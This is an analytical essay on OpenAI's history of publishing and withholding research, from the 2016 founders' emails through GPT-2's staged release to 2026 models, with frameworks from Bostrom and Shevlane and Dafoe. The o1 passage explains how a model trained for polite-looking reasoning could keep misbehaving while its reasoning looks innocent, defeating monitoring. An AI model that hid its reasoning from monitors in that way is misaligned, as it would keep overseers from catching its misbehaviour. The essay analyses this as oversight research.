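On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is still secret sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned him that open sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's research director, Sutskever.

Sutskever replied within the hour and didn't dispute the argument. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He expected it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI drew nearer. He said the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes".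 Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

OpenAI published the exchange on 5 March 2024, after Musk sued it. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI (2024) presented the emails as evidence that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". In the main text of its post, it ended its quotation from Sutskever just before his remark about recruitment, which would have made the early openness look less idealistic.

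The exchange damages Musk's account. In February 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he wrote that OpenAI "was created as an open source" non-profit and that he had chosen the name for this reason. But replying "Yup" did not commit him to everything OpenAI did later. He could consistently accept that a charity should withhold dangerous science and still object to a company withholding science for profit.

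### A plan, a reservation or a breach?

The founders had thought about withholding research well before Alexander's post. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed. In November Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would refer to it.

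However, the bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016, two days after Sutskever's email, contain no such rule. The board could still have stopped a release under its general powers, but the founders had no procedure for deciding which research was dangerous. According to an early page about OpenAI, it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private" in the long term. The founders therefore expected to publish less one day, but they hardly had a settled plan for doing so.

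They soon made this expectation public. OpenAI's researchers answered questions on Reddit, apparently on 9 January 2016, a week after the email, and Futurism reported their answers. Sutskever defined "Open" in much the same way there, and said that OpenAI would be "extremely thoughtful" about distributing any discovery that made it easy to build something malicious. Brockman said that the goal of benefiting humanity was immutable and everything else was "a tactic". He said he would put safety first if it conflicted irreconcilably with openness, and that OpenAI would be open about changes in its approach unless that also seemed unsafe.

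One thing that did remain private was how much OpenAI's openness had to do with hiring. Three days before the announcement, Musk had written to Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The other was how likely the founders thought it was that they would withhold research. On Reddit, Sutskever discussed what OpenAI would do if it made a dangerous discovery, but in his email he expected it to become less open as a matter of course. A researcher who had joined because of Altman's interview with Levy and had not read the Reddit session might well have felt misled.

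The email did not breach the public promises, because only withholding something could do that, and in January 2016 OpenAI had barely begun its research. The announcement and the certificate also leave room to withhold research for safety reasons, but Altman's statement to Levy does not, and neither does the passage in the tax-exemption application, which OpenAI submitted eight months after Sutskever's email. The email is therefore best described as a reservation that the founders made public almost immediately but left out of some of their most important statements.

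That reservation covers only some reasons for secrecy. Sutskever argued that sharing science could help someone build an unsafe AI. That argument would not justify secrecy that merely protected OpenAI's sales. On the early page, OpenAI promised, "We will not keep information private for private benefit." This is the clearest limit OpenAI placed on its own secrecy, and the promise most likely to cause trouble for a company with products and investors.

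Openness can also serve private interests. In an October 2022 email to the board, Altman proposed releasing a small language model partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026). When asked in 2025 about releasing weights, he said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison, 2025), so he evidently did not believe that all of its secrecy followed from a wise original plan.

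### The deleted sentence and the Charter's forecast

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI committed to providing "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI", which then included publishing most of its AI research. But it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

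According to Civic Intelligence, OpenAI's tax return for 2018, filed on 15 November 2019, omits the sentence about openly sharing plans and capabilities. By then the Charter was 19 months old and OpenAI had a for-profit subsidiary, so either could have prompted the deletion. The Charter does not fully justify it, because OpenAI had forecast only that it would publish less research, which it could have done without deleting the sentence.

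The Charter's clause contains two predictions that outsiders can test, at least roughly. The first is that OpenAI would publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns. "Less" should mean a smaller share, since the organisation was growing. If OpenAI completed 40 projects in one year and published 30, and later completed 200 and published 60, it would have doubled its output of papers while the share it published fell from 75% to 30%. Outsiders can't count the unpublished projects, but they can see whether OpenAI still explains how it builds its most important models. They can also check whether safety and security are the reason for any decline, since a decline caused by worry about competitors would confirm only part of the prediction.

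The second prediction is that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. Nobody can measure importance directly, so the natural test is whether OpenAI shares more of this research than it did in 2018. It is better to count the safety papers, and to ask whether other labs can use what is in them, than to calculate the percentage of OpenAI's papers that concern safety. That percentage would be misleading because it can rise when the number of safety papers doesn't. If OpenAI cut its output from 100 papers a year to 40 and kept publishing ten on safety, the percentage would rise from 10% to 25%.

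## What has OpenAI published and withheld since 2019?

Since 2019 OpenAI has largely stopped explaining how it builds its strongest models. It has published more about their risks, and in 2026 it published some of their most impressive results. It usually gives safety as a reason for secrecy. Since GPT-3 it has often given commercial reasons as well, and outsiders can only sometimes tell which mattered more.

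### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The Wikipedia article *GPT-2*, archived in January 2021, describes it as a "direct scale-up" of a 2018 model, with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper on the method and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full version, which had about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI worried that people would use the full version to impersonate others online or to produce spam and abuse in bulk. The main fear, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, was convincing misinformation. OpenAI cited its Charter, released ten months earlier, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish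 less.

According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted what it called a "staged release" only in May. By November, though, OpenAI was referring to "our original staged release plan". It released four versions in nine months. The last column shows how credible people in a Cornell University survey found text from the three versions whose scores OpenAI reported.

| Parameters | Released | Credibility (out of 10) |
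|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

The February and May versions were public, although VentureBeat reported that they were for "select researchers". In May, Adam King launched TalkToTransformer, a website where anyone could try these versions.

OpenAI said in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Meanwhile, four research organisations (Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin) studied the full version of GPT-2 privately. OpenAI wrote a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models this way and published it for other labs to use.

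### What did the GPT-2 tests find?

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether people believed articles written with GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that 72% of one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 samples to show, as a propagandist would, so GPT-2's average output was probably less convincing.

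OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it justified the final release on the grounds that the full version's credibility score was only 0.19 points higher than that of the version already available. That is a sensible way to judge the last step, since withholding the full version could prevent only the additional harm. But the previous step had added 0.65 points, and a lab that compares each model only with the one before it could release a long series of slightly more dangerous models without considering the total increase in danger.

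OpenAI trained a detector that recognised about 95% of the full version's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

Raising a detector's accuracy from 95% to 99.9% greatly reduces the share of flagged posts that are genuine. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them from GPT-2. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post catches 9,500 of the fakes but also flags 49,500 genuine posts, so about five in six flagged posts are genuine. At 99.9%, it catches 9,990 fakes and flags 990 genuine posts, so only about one in eleven flagged posts is genuine.

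OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that anyone could lower a detector's accuracy by fine-tuning GPT-2. It published its detector anyway to help other researchers, while admitting that this would also help people evade it.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that these could write propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for such schemes and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

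### The complaints about hype and secrecy

MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought OpenAI had taken a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar complained on Twitter that OpenAI was spreading fear about a fairly ordinary advance and making its work impossible to reproduce. Many of her colleagues shared both complaints.

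The complaint about reproducibility was partly right. Without the full model, other scientists could not check whether OpenAI's published samples were typical. But by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own versions of GPT-2. The paper described the method, which was mostly a familiar one applied on a larger scale. OpenAI had therefore delayed other researchers and any well-funded propagandists, but had not stopped them.

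OpenAI did change how other careful labs behaved, at least for some months. Hugging Face decided not to release a large version of GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built a similar model, GROVER, and held back its larger versions, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. But this restraint was voluntary and didn't last. By November other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release mainly to give the field a full test case.

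Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model at first. Its first product was more than a year away, and a company protecting a product would be unlikely to release the full model eventually, as OpenAI did. A publicity stunt is harder to rule out, because OpenAI had already received most of the attention in February, whatever it released later. Internal messages from before the announcement would be the best evidence. If they showed that staff had discussed newspaper coverage more than phishing, the critics would have a strong case.

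### Was the worry about GPT-2 misplaced?

In the April 2026 post that included his five principles, Altman recalled that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights. "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry," he wrote.

A harmless outcome doesn't show that the decision was bad. Suppose OpenAI had thought in February 2019 that there was a 5% chance that releasing GPT-2 at once would do 100 units of harm. Suppose also that delay would cost researchers and other users 2 units, and that a staged release would reveal the danger in time to prevent the harm in half of the bad cases. The expected losses would be:

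Immediate release: 0.05 × 100 = 5

Staged release: 2 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 4.5

Staged release is slightly better here, although it would look needless afterwards 95% of the time. Under these assumptions, the two options are equal if the chance of harm is 4%, and below that OpenAI should have released the full model immediately. Whether staged release was justified therefore depends on whether OpenAI could reasonably have put the chance of harm above a threshold like this, given what it knew then.

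The critics have a point. OpenAI wrote in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely once such models' outputs were "more reliable and coherent". It could already have seen in February, by reading enough of GPT-2's output, that the model often became incoherent. But nobody had much experience of how people would use a machine that wrote passable English, and the staged release gave OpenAI some.

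OpenAI also seems to have been right to expect the kind of harm it had in mind from language models in general, though GPT-2 itself was too weak to cause it. In October 2026 OpenAI published a report on "AI-enabled 'false front' operations" that it had disrupted, so people now use AI for organised deception.

Altman says OpenAI learned its policy of iterative deployment from the episode, and he calls the policy one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out. He argues that society must "contend with each successive level of AI capability" and needs time to do so.

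With GPT-2, OpenAI held back a finished model while outsiders studied it, and said that a partner's findings or evidence of misuse could change its plans. Under iterative deployment, it learns mostly from people who already use the latest model. This gives it far more information, but OpenAI can learn from harm only after it happens, so the policy is safest if each step is small and OpenAI can reverse its mistakes.

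Iterative deployment also suits a company that sells access to its models. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* argues that the principles double as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. The article notes that Altman wants to put AI in as many hands as possible but doesn't present a variety of competing providers as an alternative to concentrated power, so OpenAI could remain the central supplier. This commercial incentive doesn't make the policy wrong, but it makes frequent releases weak evidence of a concern for safety, since OpenAI would have a reason to make them anyway. A release that OpenAI postponed or reversed because of what it had learned from the previous one would be better evidence.

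### From GPT-3 to gpt-oss

In 2020 OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3, which gave its size (175 billion parameters) and the sources of its training data. OpenAI withheld the weights and offered only hosted access. It gave three reasons at the time: sales would pay for its research, most small organisations could not afford to run such a large model, and it could respond to misuse more easily if GPT-3 stayed on its own servers.

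The risk of misuse is a real safety reason for withholding the weights, because OpenAI could not have recalled them after releasing them. However, in September 2020 Microsoft announced that it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3. An exclusive licence is a commercial term, even though caution might lead a lab to share a model with only one trusted partner.

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report contained test scores and a long account of the risks, but nothing about the model's size, hardware, data or training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and that he expected safety to become more important. His remark is good evidence because he volunteered the less flattering explanation. OpenAI was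 publishing less, as it had predicted in its 2018 Charter, but not mainly because of the safety and security concerns it had cited there.

OpenAI said in the report that it planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. If it published their advice, readers could see which details the advisers considered dangerous and which they considered merely valuable to a competitor.

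In September 2024, OpenAI had to decide whether to show users the long chain of reasoning that its new model, o1, writes out before it answers. It hid the raw reasoning and showed them a summary. OpenAI said it had considered user experience, "competitive advantage" and its wish to monitor the reasoning. The competitive risk was that rivals could collect the reasoning and train their own models on it.

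The safety argument is that if users could read all of the model's reasoning, OpenAI might feel pressure to train the model to keep it polite. A model trained that way could keep misbehaving while its reasoning looked innocent, which would make the reasoning much less useful for monitoring.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests that competition is a likelier reason than monitoring for continuing to hide the reasoning of its stronger models, which rivals would be keener to copy. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Anyone who runs them can read their raw reasoning. OpenAI had avoided training that reasoning to look good, and it warned developers not to show it directly to their users. It had found a way to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring without hiding it.

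Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested its potential for misuse by fine-tuning it, as the Middlebury researchers had done with GPT-2. Staff made the larger version as good as they could at biology and hacking. They concluded that it still fell short of the High level in the Preparedness Framework and found that it added little to what people could already do with other developers' open models. Altman had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests.

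The delay and the tests are evidence of caution, since the delay gave more time to developers in China whose open models were already popular. But the tests show only what OpenAI could achieve with the techniques of 2025. Someone may find a better way to fine-tune gpt-oss in a few years, and OpenAI will not be able to withdraw the weights. OpenAI released them at least partly for commercial reasons, and it kept the training data and much of the method private.

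Meanwhile, OpenAI has published a great deal about safety. Its *Safety* page lists nine items from between 7 October and 9 November 2026, including an account of how OpenAI detects misaligned behaviour in its models, the new version of its rules for how models should behave, and a tool called Control Room for tracking and stopping AI workloads. This fits the Charter's prediction that safety research would become a more important part of what OpenAI shares. But the count slightly overstates how much safety research OpenAI has shared, because some items describe a particular product's safeguards, which other labs can't easily reuse, and one announces GPT-6 Cyber, a new model for defensive hackers.

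### GPT-6 Cyber

By 2026 OpenAI was setting different limits for different groups of users. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, to vetted security workers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models can do towards checking who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they passed its checks.

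OpenAI warned in August that its unreleased Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities, saying it wanted to be transparent about "this potential shift in capabilities". Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September but held back some of those abilities.

OpenAI then released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, initially to a small group of approved customers. It limited access because of the risk that criminals could use the model for attacks, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI trains its Cyber models to be better at security work and to refuse fewer requests that could help an attacker as well as a defender, which makes GPT-6 Cyber more dangerous than the public model.

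The danger is credible. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. Programmers have been inspecting both projects for years. In a July study, researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model then among the best at such work, developed less than a fifth as many attacks on Linux.

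OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announces the model's launch and links to a system card. OpenAI also disclosed the numbers of flaws, warning defenders without telling attackers where to look.

A lot of money is also involved. The research firm Gartner expects worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. In August, OpenAI hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*, reported in September that OpenAI was planning the model together with a security product. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) lists the price as $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that a customer sends and $100 per million that the model generates, well above the price of OpenAI's general models.

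These motives are compatible, since a company can restrict a dangerous model and also charge a lot for it. In the short run, OpenAI loses sales by turning customers away. Its decisions about particular customers would be more informative. If safety comes first, OpenAI should refuse a large bank with weak internal security and admit the volunteers who maintain important free software, even if they can't pay. OpenAI could publish how many applicants it has rejected and on what grounds, without naming them.

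OpenAI also said that within weeks it would extend access to all customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for simulated attacks and other advanced work. It would be reassuring if OpenAI explained what it had learned from the first customers before admitting the rest, as it did between the releases of GPT-2.

### The mathematical results of 2026

OpenAI's biggest scientific disclosure concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It published the proof as a paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, and as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

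OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about how its system found the proof. It asked some groups of AI agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It later passed the best ideas from each group to the others. The agents finished about 88 hours after the first of them started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version.

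OpenAI said much less about the model that powered the agents. It described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and said that training had begun on 28 August and was still going on. It did not disclose the model's size, data or training method, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* confirms that the public could not use the model.

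Anandkumar's old complaint about reproducibility has less force for the Navier–Stokes proof. In 2019 researchers needed GPT-2 itself to check OpenAI's claims about it, whereas anyone can check the proof without the model behind it, though they cannot repeat the discovery. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that only organisations with similar sums to spend could get such results, and calls this an uncomfortable prospect for mathematics.

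OpenAI said it made the announcement to inform the world about the pace of AI progress and to tell people what to expect from upcoming models. This is a legitimate public service, and governments would want to know, but a company would say the same in an advertisement. One way to tell the difference is to check whether OpenAI reported failures, since people trying to judge the pace of progress would learn a lot from them but they make poor advertising. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few other important ones, and they used about 300 billion tokens in all. It did not name those other problems or report how far the agents had got on the problems they didn't solve.

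When OpenAI kept the model private, it wrote that it was concentrating on understanding the model and would use what it learned to pace further advances. It did not cite a specific danger, as it later did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment tests. The model was still in training, which was reason enough not to release it. OpenAI also withheld the training method without mentioning either of two good reasons for secrecy: the method would help competitors, and it might help someone careless build an equally strong model.

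Rivalry did affect who could share credit for OpenAI's result. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result, but made clear that it would not invite Alpöge to be a co-author, because it competes with Anthropic. This is a rare case of an explicit commercial reason for a publication decision.

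Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his sessions with its coding tool Codex, into which he and Alpöge had put all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data. He asked again about training and, by his account, got no answer. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "de-identified data derived from their usage" was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It added that its proofs were very different from Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

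Mathematicians can verify the proof, as The Next Web notes, but nobody outside the company can inspect the training process. This secrecy harms other scientists. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI could let an independent auditor search the training data for Buckmaster's drafts. That would reveal nothing useful to a competitor or a criminal, so neither commercial secrecy nor safety is a good reason to refuse.

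In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for multiplying whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Scott Aaronson explained that month in *The Mathocalypse* that the algorithms need very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the size of the input. An algorithm is more directly useful than a proof, because a programmer can put it into other software without access to the model that found it. But the reduction is so small that OpenAI probably gave up little of commercial value.

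### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published previously secret perplexity measurements for its main models since GPT-3.5. The measurements (lower is better) were taken before any further training to answer questions or reason.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

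log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. GPT-3.5's uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.1 for the mathematical model. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

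In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He published them because he wants AI developers to agree on safety standards and thinks perplexity could be a common measure for these. OpenAI was putting a safety reason for openness ahead of a commercial reason for secrecy, the opposite of what Sutskever had described in 2023.

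Researchers who worry about AI risk were pleased that OpenAI shared the figures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thanks the company for doing so despite the real disadvantage to itself, and calls on Anthropic and Google to do the same. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, also hoped other companies would follow.

The perplexity figures are less useful than they look, however, because they leave out everything a model learns after its initial training. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 almost three years after GPT-4, and it was far more capable, but the two models have similar scores.

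Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8. Its score for the word is ln 8, or about 2.08. Another model splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. The whole word still has a probability of 1/8, but the average score per token is ln 2, or about 0.69. The second model looks three times better, though both predicted the word equally well. Testers could fix this by averaging over characters, but differences in training data would remain.

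Outsiders cannot check the scores either. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured them on its own internal source code. Keeping a test text private makes sense, since a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well. But a rival cannot run the same test, and a regulator would have to trust OpenAI's numbers. An independent body could solve both problems by testing every company's models on its own secret text.

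OpenAI also withheld the information competitors would probably value most. Raschka would like the same chart to include the amount of computing used to train each model, which would show how efficiently OpenAI turns computing power into better predictions. The published figures reflect well on OpenAI because they show that its models have improved very quickly in 2026. OpenAI's commitment to this kind of openness will be easier to judge when it has a disappointing score to report, or if its rivals decline to publish theirs.

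## When does publishing a breakthrough make people safer?

Publishing a breakthrough makes people safer when defenders can learn more from it than attackers can, and can act on it in time. This is usually true of safety findings and of software flaws that already have a fix. It is much less likely to be true of the weights of a model that finds thousands of software flaws, because nobody can recall the weights and fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. A lab should therefore have to show that an irreversible release is safe enough, and to justify keeping an ordinary result secret.

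### Kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separately considered openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because a lab can be open about some of these and closed about others.

He thought almost any increase in openness would do good in the short term. Ideas and software cost very little to copy, so more people benefit if they are free. A law that forced every lab to be open might discourage investment, since companies would earn less from their discoveries, but a single lab that chose to publish more would probably speed up progress a little.

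His long-term assessment is less favourable, because he expects openness to matter most when somebody is close to building AI far more capable than people. Two problems then become urgent: making the AI do what its designers intend, and getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good. The table gives his view of each kind of openness at that stage, except data, which he does not assess separately.

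| What the lab is open about | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | A small group is less likely to monopolise AI | A closer race, with less time for safety |
| Safety techniques and risks | Other labs and outside researchers can use and improve them | Few, unless they reveal how to build the AI |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may speed up |
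| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust the lab and cooperate | Few |

OpenAI deleted a promise to share its "plans and capabilities," both of which Bostrom considers relatively safe to share. He notes that society can use this information to prepare for advanced AI without needing the technical details.

He also discusses the strategy Sutskever described in his 2016 email, of being open early and closing later. This could bring the early benefits of openness without most of the later danger. But if a lab can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI, and that guarantee was one of the main reasons for openness.

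### The case for publishing

Outsiders can catch mistakes that a developer has missed or would rather not see. Bostrom suggests that outside scrutiny helps safety work more than it helps other research. A lab that overrates its model's abilities soon finds out because the model fails at its tasks, but it may not learn that it has overrated the model's safety until there is an accident.

The security analyst Patrick Garrity did this kind of checking in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Anthropic had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in open-source software and published a ledger of the results. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while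 the ledger showed 202. His employer sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat his count.

Garrity needed only the ledger for this, but some other research requires the model's weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions studies of how models work internally, and adds that companies regularly retire their hosted models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. Even with the weights, it is hard to tell without the training data whether a model did well on a test because the questions were in that data.

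Defenders can also use a breakthrough to protect themselves. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model. Mozilla was one of a limited number of organisations with access, so its success is a much better argument for giving defenders a new tool early than for giving it to everyone.

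OpenAI's founders wanted openness to stop anyone from monopolising AI. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that open weights let people adapt a model to their own values, whereas the developer of a closed model decides alone what it may do. But they doubt that open weights would do much to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power. Bostrom argues that if every lab has the same algorithms, the one with the most computing power is likely to win, so openness may favour those who are already rich and powerful. He also doubts that a large number of AIs would keep one another in check, because AIs built from the same published code might all have the same fault.

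Finally, secrecy achieves little if somebody else is about to make the same discovery. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that already had patches when Anthropic reported them. Keeping a model closed also gives only a temporary lead. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is about as good as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier.

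In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the likelihood that another group will publish the same work. If each of ten labs publishes because another probably would, all ten publish, even if each would have preferred that nobody did. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that each lab ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

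This is good advice for labs that influence one another, as several did for a few months after OpenAI withheld GPT-2. It is less convincing when a rival will publish regardless. Even then, a lab has reason to plan for the end of secrecy, but only sometimes to publish immediately, because six months of secrecy can be valuable. For example, if a hospital learns of a flaw in January and criminals won't discover it until July, the hospital has time to install a fix.

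### The case for withholding

The most familiar reason for withholding a breakthrough is that people might misuse it. Kapoor and colleagues, who are sympathetic to open models, accept that once a lab releases a model's weights, it cannot monitor how people use them or take the weights back.

Publication also helps rivals, including careless ones, which was Alexander's objection to OpenAI's founding plan. Bostrom makes the same argument about a lab that needs another six months to finish its AI's controls. He adds that researchers may be unable to do the safety work in advance, because the right controls may depend on details of the finished system, and that the controls may make the AI worse. A lab with a long lead could run a safe AI a hundred times slower than an unsafe one and stay ahead, at least for a while, but a lab in a close race could not.

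A lead improves safety only if the lab would use it to slow down. OpenAI paused twice in 2026, once for two weeks and once for eleven days, far less than the six months in Bostrom's example. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a secretive lab is saving time for safety work or just trying to win. The argument would be more credible from a lab that said in advance what it would do with its lead and let outside assessors check.

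People who agree about all these effects can still disagree about openness if they value future generations differently. Bostrom points out that almost 1% of the people alive today die each year, so somebody who cares mainly about them has a strong reason to want advanced AI soon, in case it leads to cures. Those who care just as much about people living centuries from now should worry less about a delay and more about a catastrophe that humanity never recovers from.

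### Does the knowledge help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of research would increase or reduce deliberate harm. They leave out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, which might justify a lab in publishing something that made people slightly less secure.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from other attackers. They also gain little if they don't understand the research or lack the equipment and skills to apply it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Research on defences can also help attackers, as OpenAI admitted when it published its GPT-2 detector.

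How much publication helps defenders, too, depends on whether they already had the knowledge and can apply it. It also depends on how many people will start to work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to spread. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete defence was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand around the world. Knowledge about nuclear weapons is even less useful to defenders, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

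Software flaws are a much easier case. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, so secrecy offers limited protection. Security researchers therefore usually publish a flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it. In the dispute over GPT-2, both OpenAI and its critics borrowed from this practice.

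Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with computer security is often misleading, because many misuses of AI exploit people's habits, which are much harder to change than code. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can change. A company could try to detect fake voices, but it might have to monitor every call and would sometimes flag genuine callers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications would make people less secure, and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security.

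### A model that finds software flaws

If the comparison works anywhere in AI, it should work for a model that finds software flaws, since the targets are software. But releasing the model is very different from publishing one of the flaws. The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's questions to Heron, the hypothetical model that finds flaws in hospital software, and to a single flaw Heron has found.

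| Question | One flaw | Heron's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Quite possibly, since many people look for flaws | Only when another lab catches up |
| Could they use it? | Yes, with some skill | Yes, with rented servers; Heron supplies much of the skill |
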